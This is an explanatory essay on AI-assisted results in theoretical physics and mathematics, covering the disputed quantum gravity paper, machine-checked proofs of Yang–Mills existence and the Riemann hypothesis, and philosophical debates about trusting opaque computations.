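General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. When physicists treat small ripples in spacetime as quantum particles and calculate how those particles interact, they get infinities that the usual methods can't remove. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is also affiliated with Stanford, proposed a way around this in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, a paper of about 80 pages. He considers the region between a flash of light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He solves the conditions that general relativity imposes on the region's boundary, turns the remaining quantities into quantum operators, and joins many such regions together.

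Chandrasekaran says this gives a finite amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives infinity. He also derives the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. According to Exame (2026), he worked with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes, on computers OpenAI provided.

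An exact answer can be finite even if its expansion is not. A simple integral, unrelated to Chandrasekaran's own formula, shows how. Let k stand for energy and G for the strength of gravity:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln((1 + G)/G)

For G = 0.01 this is 4.62. Dropping the term Gk because G is small leaves ∫dk/k, which is infinite. This is a mistake because Gk isn't small at high energies, however small G is. Squaring the bracket (1 + Gk) also gives a finite integral, 3.63, and dropping Gk again makes it infinite. Both expressions remove the infinity, but they can't both describe gravity, so a finite amplitude removes one objection to a theory without showing that the theory is consistent or true.

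Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, published a critique titled *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026) the day after the paper appeared. He argues that the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity, and he objects to steps that he thinks it assumes or avoids.

The first is the move from classical to quantum quantities. Oppenheim thinks the classical part looks sound, but there is more than one way to make the move, and he expects different choices to lead to different quantum theories. Part of the difficulty is that the order of multiplication matters in quantum mechanics. For a particle with position x and momentum p, the expressions xp²x and ½(x²p² + p²x²) are the same classically but differ by ħ² in quantum mechanics, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The classical theory doesn't determine which one to use. Oppenheim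 also says that the paper doesn't compare its method with the main alternative, imposing gravity's conditions after making the theory quantum.

He makes three further objections:

- General relativity does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and a quantum version must keep this symmetry. According to Oppenheim, the paper imposes it as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
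- The black-hole entropy should come from counting microscopic states. The paper takes an older route that needs the number of states in a region to be finite, and Oppenheim says its proof of this assumes what it sets out to show.
- The argument that the theory turns into general relativity at large scales relies on a Hamiltonian, the operator that governs change over time, which the paper never constructs.

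The two physicists directly contradict each other on the axioms. Chandrasekaran writes in his introduction that an appendix shows his formulation of gravity satisfies them, so a specialist could settle this point by working through that appendix. On the number of states, Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* reports that a footnote in the paper calls one step of the argument heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved, which supports Oppenheim.

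Oppenheim also had Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against each. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim knows the field well enough to trust the overall conclusion, but he hasn't checked every detail of the agents' work, so the tally is weaker evidence than the objections he explains himself. Xataka notes that he also works on a rival theory, which is a good reason for someone else to check his objections too.

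Some evidence does support Chandrasekaran, who calculated a small correction to the entropy of large black holes and got the same coefficient that the physicist Ashoke Sen had found by a different method. This is a real test, because an error could easily have changed the number. But the correction depends on how gravity behaves at low energies, where any successful theory has to agree with general relativity, so the match does little to test the theory at the high energies where the infinities arise.

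The reactions collected in Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI znalazło rozwiązanie?* were mostly critical. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt by OpenAI, and the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that it contains no testable hypothesis. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable, calling it an interesting project that would have taken years without AI. Kajuri thought that such a paper would have drawn less excitement and milder criticism before AI. Xataka also wrote that the work seemed remarkable, pending expert review, but noted that it leaves out matter and predicts nothing that can currently be measured.

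Chandrasekaran himself says that people must judge whether a result is legitimate or relevant. In his account, the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions, while the agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and review arguments. The scientist is therefore responsible for the most disputed parts of this paper, its assumptions.

### Time to produce and time to check

| Work | Producing it | Checking it |
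|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | 12 hours for the proof | A week for the physicists to break down the proof, check it by hand and write the paper |
| Jamming relation | 40 prompts, most of the proof by Claude alone | Parisi and Zamponi went through the proof, found inconsistencies and edited the draft |
| TheoPhysEval | Less than $3 per problem for Astra, usually with a limit of 8 hours | Automatic comparison of numbers, then a second look by specialists where Astra disagreed |
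| CritPt, one of the tests in the Yale audit | Models answered all 70 problems | The team had enough experts to audit only 56 |
| Quantum gravity paper | Months of work with Astra | First detailed objections within a day, but no full independent evaluation at that point |

The physicists spent a week checking the gluon proof and writing the paper, about 14 times as long as the model took to produce the proof. This was still quick, because they already knew the problem well. They had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT on the complicated expressions the previous spring, without success. They had also worked out those expressions themselves, so they had correct small cases to compare with, which a newcomer would have had to derive first.

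Checking is even faster when the whole answer is already known. Kagan-Kans describes a Turkish physicist whose doctoral thesis had taken a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced its core in 10 hours, and the physicist could compare the result with the thesis. Physicists had no complete answer to compare with the 110 pages on gravitons. At an hour per page, rederiving them all would take one physicist almost three working weeks.

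AI can also run some of the checks. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used Astra for a 123-page paper on simulating the weak nuclear force, according to *AI and Chiral Fermions*. Astra led the proof. Craig and his colleagues proposed the tests, including computer-checked proofs, and Astra ran them and wrote up some of the results. This saves people a lot of time, but when the same model writes a proof and tests it, people still have to confirm that each test checks the claim they care about.

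Karch has agents running almost 24 hours a day, and Kagan-Kans says that Matthew Schwartz at Harvard uses them even more aggressively. Ansari and colleagues cite two of Schwartz's 2026 publications, a particle physics calculation and an essay for Anthropic about AI as a graduate student, among cases where models derived new results with expert guidance or outside verification. Expert guidance and verification are growing much more slowly than the number of calculations. The Yale team had dozens of physicists but still lacked the people and expertise to review the models' answers to 14 problems.

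## Does a machine-checked proof settle a result that nobody has understood?

A machine check settles whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether the formal statement means what people think it means, and it doesn't explain why the statement is true. It still removes the main difficulty with long derivations, because the proof assistant Lean checks every step, however many there are.

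### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. For the cart under a steady push, where Ft = mv follows from F = ma and v = at, they look like this:

```
theorem push (F m a v t : ℝ) (h₁ : F = m * a) (h₂ : v = a * t) :
    F * t = m * v := by
  rw [h₁, h₂]
  ring
```

The first two lines are the statement, which introduces five real numbers, lists the two assumptions and gives the conclusion. The last two lines are the proof. The command `rw` replaces *F* with *ma* and *v* with *at*, and `ring` then confirms by ordinary algebra that the two sides are equal. Lean turns these commands into a chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

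Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Unlike a language model, the kernel applies its rules literally and never guesses. An author could still add a convenient axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader would soon find it.

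Lean can't check whether a theorem states what people meant it to state. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a 1 m pendulum takes 5 s to swing there and back, and writes the theorem as "there is a motion that obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ and repeats every 5 s." Lean would accept a very short proof, because a motionless pendulum obeys the equation and counts as repeating after any interval. To exclude this case, the theorem must specify that the pendulum starts from rest at, say, 5° and that 5 s is the shortest interval after which the motion repeats. The theorem is then false and can't be proved.

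A reader can therefore skip a Lean proof but has to read the statement and every definition it uses. That takes a minute for the pendulum, but for a quantum field theory it may take a specialist to understand the definitions alone.

Most results in theoretical physics have no rigorous proof for Lean to check. Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, points out that physicists justify most of them by arguments they trust, and that for many no rigorous proof is within reach. Douglas's example is the Seiberg–Witten solution, an exact description of a close relative of Yang–Mills theory. Physicists can write the assumptions behind such a result into Lean as axioms and have it check the rest of the reasoning, which makes the result as reliable as the axioms.

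We also learn little from a successful check about why a theorem holds. In the cart proof, `ring` omits only a line of algebra that anyone can redo. But a million-line proof may contain a few important ideas among hundreds of thousands of routine steps, and the kernel does not distinguish between them.

### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Electromagnetism is the simplest version. Two beams of light pass through each other because the electromagnetic field doesn't act on itself, whereas the fields behind the nuclear forces do. Let A and B be a field's components in two directions, x and y. Leaving aside differences in convention, the strength of the field is

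F = ∂B/∂x − ∂A/∂y + g(AB − BA)

where ∂B/∂x is the rate at which B changes in the x direction and g sets the strength of the force. In electromagnetism, A and B are ordinary numbers, so AB = BA and the last term vanishes. For the nuclear forces, they are matrices, which give different results when multiplied in a different order. The energy depends on F², so it now contains products of three and four field components, and these describe gluons acting on one another. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory contains only such force-carrying fields, without quarks or electrons.

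To make a prediction, physicists take a weighted average over every possible shape of the field. Space and time contain infinitely many points, and nobody had defined this average in a way that satisfied mathematicians. One remedy is to replace space and time with a grid of points in a box. A grid with ten points in each of the four directions has 10,000 points. For the strong force, each point needs 32 numbers, so the average runs over 320,000 variables. That is a lot, but such an average can be defined without difficulty in principle. Mathematicians then have to make the grid infinitely fine and the box infinitely large, and show that the predictions converge to those of a genuine quantum theory.

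Physicists rarely worry about this, because their approximations and simulations agree with experiments. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) adds that in a controversial enough case they might want a mathematical proof to convince sceptics, and they didn't have one. Few people tried to provide one, since the problem looked too difficult and not very urgent.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Yang-Mills problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) explains that a solution must prove both that the quantum theory exists and that it has a mass gap. A theory has a mass gap if its lightest particle has a mass m greater than zero. Any disturbance of empty space then requires an energy of at least Δ = mc². Electromagnetism has no such minimum, because light can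 have arbitrarily little energy if its wavelength is long enough.

In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten wrote that nobody knew of any interacting theory in four dimensions that satisfied a reasonable set of axioms. They thought even a construction in a finite space would be a major breakthrough, and they knew of no way to extend one to infinite space.

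### OpenAI's proof and the committee that checked it

According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company's models wrote the proof more than a month before they finished formalising it. OpenAI then asked David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, to organise a group of outside physicists.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
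|---|---|
| 9 September | A model produced the written proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. |
| 16 October | OpenAI finished the Lean formalisation. |
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result and left the release of the material to Gross's committee. |
| 10 November | The committee declared itself satisfied with the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. |
| 25 November | The committee released all the material it still held. |

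Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the other members as Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe is a leading figure in making such theories rigorous and helped found the Clay Institute, and Douglas has followed the problem for more than 20 years. Gross, Klebanov and Nekrasov are distinguished theorists, but the blogger 4gravitons notes that Gross is not known for this kind of mathematics, and doesn't know of any direct connection between the other two and the problem.

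The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean version to about a million lines. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Balaban's method starts from a very fine grid, groups neighbouring points into blocks and averages over the details in each one. This leaves a coarser grid with slightly different rules for the field. If each round doubles the spacing, ten rounds make the grid about a thousand times coarser. The hard part is proving that the errors stay under control through any number of rounds, since the original grid has to become infinitely fine. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem description, as saying that Balaban's programme had no obvious showstoppers but was very complicated. Witten believes that ten people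 like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

On 3 November, the committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones, and whether the formalisation agreed with the written version. They did not try to check the argument line by line. In their verdict a week later, they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147 pages. They didn't need to understand them to know that the Lean proof was valid. In their view, the hard question for a problem like this one is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

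The machine-checked proof did not quite settle the result at first. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in question is Yang–Mills theory. The risk is the same as with the motionless pendulum, because a theory whose particles never interact can satisfy the general axioms of quantum field theory. A proof that *some* theory satisfies them therefore shows very little. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. This is better evidence than OpenAI's original theorem because the people who chose the tests knew what the theory should look like and had no stake in the model's success.

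The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Lean can't detect this, since a missing citation doesn't affect the logic. But citations matter to anyone who wants to understand the proof, because a specialist who knows that a step comes from Balaban can look up Balaban's explanation and concentrate on the new steps.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof establishes that at least one infinitely large version of pure Yang–Mills theory exists. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper accompanying the Lean code states that it does not prove the mass gap or the uniqueness of this infinite version.

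Without uniqueness, a prediction can be ambiguous, as it is for an ordinary magnet. Below a certain temperature, the atoms in a magnet tend to line up. If the atoms along the walls of a box all point up, or all point down, most of the atoms inside point the same way, however large the box is. The infinite magnet therefore has at least two versions, and a physicist has to specify which one a prediction is about.

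Now suppose that the walls point up for the first box, down for the second, larger one, and so on. The average direction jumps between, say, +0.9 and −0.9 and never settles. A mathematician can still prove that a limit exists by picking every other box. Whenever a list of numbers stays within fixed bounds, some selection from it must settle down, a property called compactness. This kind of argument proves that a limit exists, but not which limit it is or whether there are others.

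Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects that OpenAI proved existence by compactness alone, which the prize problem excludes. The official description does exclude it, unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap or the axioms. Woit says OpenAI has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable, so he calls its statement that it has solved part of the prize problem extremely misleading.

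The committee judged that the proof completes the existence part. The disagreement is therefore about whether the stronger tests establish enough about the limit to qualify for the exception. The tests were meant to show that the limit is Yang–Mills theory and not something simpler, which compactness alone doesn't show. But they don't establish the mass gap, which comes first in the official description. Jaffe helped write the exclusion and also sat on the committee that approved the proof, so the committee is unlikely to have overlooked it, although the committee has no power to award the prize. Even if Woit is right about the wording, the result goes well beyond what anyone had achieved when Jaffe and Witten wrote the description.

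Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work. He thinks a proof of the mass gap would be different, because it might help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. OpenAI's model could draw on Balaban's work for the existence proof, but Witten believes nothing similar is available for the mass gap. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off".

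Vishnu Jejjala, a theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, similarly says the model succeeded because the theory was already known, a strategy existed, and a computer could verify the answer line by line. He says the proof offers certainty without clarity, and that for physicists the real result is understanding the reasoning. HeadTopics' headline, that leading physicists "reject" the claim, is stronger than Jejjala's position. Of the physicists in the article, only George Ellis directly doubts that the proof is valid, and a successful Lean check is strong evidence that it is.

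### The dispute over withholding the text

OpenAI described the manuscripts it announced on 26 October as "raw research data", which outside experts would turn into understanding. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć* reports that the experts work unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and draw their own conclusions. The company seeks no academic credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, and it let the physicists decide when to release the Yang–Mills material. They held it back while they checked it. After their verdict, they published the Lean code but withheld the 1,147 pages for another two weeks.

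Many mathematicians and physicists objected to this secrecy. The group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on how to release its results called for immediate publication. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London thought the secrecy risked needless errors and an illusion of progress. By contrast, Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who were attempting the same problem with AI, had put their unfinished work online.

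Douglas and colleagues defend the delay. They had not expected or asked for OpenAI's claim, and thought they should check it before passing it on, as they would anyone's claim. They argue that the weak theorem and the missing credit show why a short, fixed delay is useful, because it lets a group publish the material with an explanation of what it establishes. They compare this to arXiv, where physicists post their papers and moderators hold some submissions for a few days.

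Woit thinks the comparison fails because OpenAI had already publicised its claims. In his version of the analogy, arXiv would post extraordinary titles and abstracts but keep the papers secret. He also points out that once the Lean code was public, there was little sense in hiding the text. Within hours, other groups had AI agents working from the code to write their own explanations.

Woit is right about the order of events. Because of the delay, the claim circulated for a month without its evidence. Besides the result on pure Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI had announced proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and for a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. When the text came out, Woit objected that its unified theory has no Higgs field, which in the Standard Model gives particles such as the electron their mass. A theory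 without one can't be a completion of the Standard Model, however sound the mathematics, and nobody outside the project could check for one during that month. If OpenAI had waited to announce the result until the committee was ready to publish, readers would have had the benefits of the check without having to wait for the evidence.

On the same day, OpenAI also announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. This time it released the AI's text at once. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Their quick response is a good argument for releasing material early, although the two cases differ. Computer scientists had long agreed on what the hypothesis states, so nobody had to spend two weeks checking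 whether the theorem was the right one.

The committee eventually gave way, but it did not concede the argument. It now says that a group which delays results should not also write the policy on delays. It wants physicists to agree on a policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and will not hold anything back until they do. It marked each item in the release of 25 November as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of.

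### When the code and the paper contain different proofs

An earlier result shows why the committee was right to compare the formalisation with the written proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the work used 10,000 AI agents. The company published a paper and a Lean proof.

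On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result, because the code seems to contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

If the published proof differs from the formalised one, Lean has checked only the formalised one. For example, a physicist can derive a pendulum's period from the forces on the weight or from its energy. Suppose someone publishes the derivation from forces but formalises the one from energy. Lean then confirms the period, but the published derivation could still contain a mistake. Students who learn from it might apply the mistaken step to another problem where it gives a wrong answer.

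The mismatch matters most for a proof that people are still trying to understand, since they start with the paper. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians had been trying to follow the Navier–Stokes proof since its release, and knew it was worth the effort because of the Lean certificate. Hansen's result means that the certificate doesn't show that the text they were reading is correct. Studying the argument in the code would be more useful, but the code is much harder to read.

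Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told the Royal Society meeting that AI labs are doing only one part of the job. The Yang–Mills committee set out to do some of the rest. But since its members don't claim to understand the written proof fully, they can hardly have confirmed that it matches the code at every step. Even clear explanations that AI agents have written from the code may leave out or alter the argument that Lean checked.

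### From 17 million lines to 76,000

For the Riemann hypothesis, there was at first no written proof at all. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no value. According to the hypothesis, apart from s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean.

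The Lean community certified it the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the joint statement by the developers and users of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib. They checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Mathlib already contained one, which specialists in Lean and in number theory had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
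3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered. This is about as thorough as a check can be, and it was fast mainly because a library already contained an agreed statement of the problem. The Yang–Mills committee had no such statement and took 15 days, mostly on a question that the Riemann checkers could settle by running a program.

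But the checkers did not need to learn anything about why the hypothesis is true, and they end their statement by hoping that mathematicians will explain the new ideas. At five seconds a line, reading the 17 million lines would take about 23,600 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed by computer that it is also valid in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At the same speed, a person could read it in about 106 hours, or less than three weeks of full-time work.

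Mathematicians can shorten a formal proof much as Krenn, Drori and Adhikari stripped unneeded parts from their gravitational-wave detectors. A mathematician can delete an intermediate result and rerun Lean to check definitively whether the rest of the proof still holds. If it does, the deleted result was not essential to the final theorem.

The number of lines in a proof is only a rough guide to how much there is to understand. A single command such as `ring` can stand for a long calculation, so packing more into each line can shorten a proof while making it harder to follow. Even a short proof can remain mysterious, just as the simplified detector did for months. Explaining the Riemann proof would mean finding the few statements the argument mainly depends on, giving a reason to expect each of them to be true, and seeing whether the same ideas solve other problems. At 76,000 lines, the proof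 is short enough for a person to realistically start that work.

People have explained little of these proofs so far. For Yang–Mills theory, specialists know the general strategy because Balaban published it decades ago, but the committee has not yet fully explained the new argument. It plans to recruit more experts and hold meetings to help physicists understand the argument. By October, mathematicians had understood enough of the Navier–Stokes proof to find that there may be two proofs instead of one.

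Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had warned of this in September. In a letter reported by The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that companies often announce solutions too quickly to write them up in a way that isolates the new methods and cites earlier work. The missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof fits that complaint well.

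The Clay Institute also requires more than a valid proof to award its prize. A solution normally has to appear in a refereed journal, although the institute's board can accept a less strict form of publication. Mathematicians then have at least two years to examine the solution, and the institute has to be satisfied that they generally accept it. The institute has moved the Riemann hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of active ones, according to HeadTopics' Japanese edition.

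## Is it reasonable to accept a result that no person can derive?

It can be, if there is good evidence for the result that doesn't depend on following how the machine reached it. Physicists already accept some results that nobody can derive. Cosmologists, for example, describe how dark matter thins out around a galaxy with formulas fitted to simulations. In one common formula, the density is proportional to

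1 / [r(1 + r)²]

where r is the distance from the centre, in units of a length that differs from galaxy to galaxy. Close to the centre, the density falls as 1/r, and far out it falls as 1/r³. Gambhir and colleagues point out that physicists know how the parameters of such formulas shape the output, but can't explain why the formulas have this shape. A large neural network is harder to accept because people can't see how it works either. Philosophers disagree about what could make up for that.

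### What nobody has checked and what nobody could check

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls an epistemically opaque process essentially opaque if human limits prevent a person from ever knowing all of its relevant elements.

Simulating one swing of the 1 m pendulum from 60° on a computer, in time steps of a thousandth of a second, takes 2,153 steps. Each step involves a sine and a few multiplications and additions. The calculation is opaque to someone who hasn't checked it, but a patient person could redo it in a few weeks. A laptop, however, can do a billion operations in a second, and a person checking one per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to get through them. Long simulations are therefore essentially opaque. The written Yang–Mills proof probably isn't, since specialists could divide up its 1,147 pages.

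Neural networks are opaque because of what training produces, not because of the training method. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first course often program that method themselves.

Beisbart objects in *Opacity thought through* (2021) that Humphreys doesn't say which elements of a simulation are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the pendulum at each moment, a scientist can look at all of them and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are individual additions in the computation, there may be too many to check, but it isn't obvious that anyone needs to know each one.

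*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a clearer definition, which treats the computation as an argument and asks whether a person could check all its steps. The idea comes from a dispute about the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. The original proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 cases. One philosopher said that nobody could survey such a proof, and another replied that the mathematicians had surveyed it by using a computer.

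Beisbart thinks that even this definition is too narrow, and calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This broader definition fits machine-checked proofs better, because a physicist who has rerun Lean on the Yang–Mills proof has checked every step with a computer's help but may still have no idea why the theorem is true.

### Trusting a process with a good record

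Durán and Formanek argue that people are justified in believing a computer's result if it comes from a process that produces mostly true results, even if nobody can check the steps behind it. They call this view computational reliabilism. A sceptic could argue that people should believe only results whose steps they can check, which would rule out those of large simulations, but Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. They adapt their view from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too, but one good cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view from simulations to machine learning.

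Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its output with measurements. The second is agreement between quite different models. For example, one simulation of an epidemic in Italy followed individual people, while another followed whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second model had 5% to 10% more of the population infected, which the researchers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly. The third source is the record of the methods used, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own. They also want reasons to trust each source, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

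The main objection is that a record is evidence only about cases like those already tested. Suppose someone picks 1,000 pendulums at random, with swings of up to 5°, and the table of periods is right every time. If the table failed in 0.3% of such cases, it would pass all 1,000 tests only 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The user can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for pendulums chosen in the same way. The record is no evidence about a swing of 60°, for which the table is wrong by about 7%.

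Durán and Formanek accept that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another. A reliabilist can reply that a good record justifies belief only in similar cases. But to know which cases are similar, a physicist needs some idea of why the result holds. Reliabilism gives physicists a good reason to use a network within its tested range, but they can't determine where that range ends from reliabilism alone.

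The objection is much weaker against Lean. Its kernel applies the same fixed rules to a proof about a cart and a proof about a quantum field, so its record on one subject is good evidence of how reliable it will be on another.

### When the machine only suggests

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity does no harm if scientists get an idea from a network and then justify it in some other way. Philosophers have long separated how people arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but that does not weaken the evidence from an experiment that confirms it.

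One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature, σ. They trained a network to predict σ from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three of the measurements accounted for most of its success. The mathematicians combined these three into a quantity they called the slope and guessed how it was related to σ. After finding knots that broke their first guess, they corrected it and proved that

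|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

where c is a constant and vol and inj are two other geometric properties of the knot. The proof doesn't mention the network, so it would be just as valid if the network's predictions had been useless.

Duede's other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the predictions. None of the three was an input or output of the network. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a simple formula with two fitted numbers predicted aftershocks as well as the network did. Duede's argument still holds, since a suggestion can be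 good wherever it comes from, but their result shows that an opaque network's success is weak evidence that a problem needs one.

The astronomers worked in the way Duede describes when they spotted a new rule in a network's answers about distant planets and then investigated it with the exact equations. But Duede concedes that opacity becomes a problem again when a network's output is the finding, as with predicted protein structures. It is also a problem when the justification is opaque. If an AI suggests a theorem and writes a million-line proof of it, people have to rely on the proof checker.

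Even a suggestion may depend on theory more than it appears to. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes cases in which scientists can interpret a model's output only by making assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to help them understand. Suppose a network sorts unusual particle collisions into groups. To conclude that one group comes from a new particle and not a detector fault, physicists must already have some idea of how new particles behave. Later experiments can correct them if they mistake a fault for a particle, but they probably won't do those experiments if they dismiss a real particle as a fault.

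### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding something with a network is weak evidence linking the network to the world, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty. Sullivan thinks the network's complexity matters much less.

Sullivan starts with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, although a coin could be in a minority without being moved. The model shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city. Even researchers who knew every move of every coin would have needed evidence about real people to find out whether this happens, and no such evidence was obtained until years later.

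Sullivan then compares three networks that are all equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, so it is less clear what its predictions reveal about the diseases themselves.
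- The last guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it partly relied on grooming and on how people pose, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

The comparison makes a good case that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because people may have to look inside a model to discover that the link is weak. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model that people could read had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had learned this because hospitals were sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network, in case it had learned the same thing without anyone being able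 to see it. They could have tested the network on asthma patients who had received ordinary care, but someone would first have had to think of checking asthma.

A strong link can also leave a result unexplained. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without deriving it from deeper principles. Kepler's third law was one such model. Astronomers had excellent evidence for it decades before Newton explained it, and were right to accept it.

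### Trusting a machine and trusting a colleague

Most physicists accept results they couldn't derive themselves. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), by the philosopher John Hardwig, gives the example of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a particular number in it was worked out. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that such knowledge depends on the character of one's colleagues, who have to be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of their own competence.

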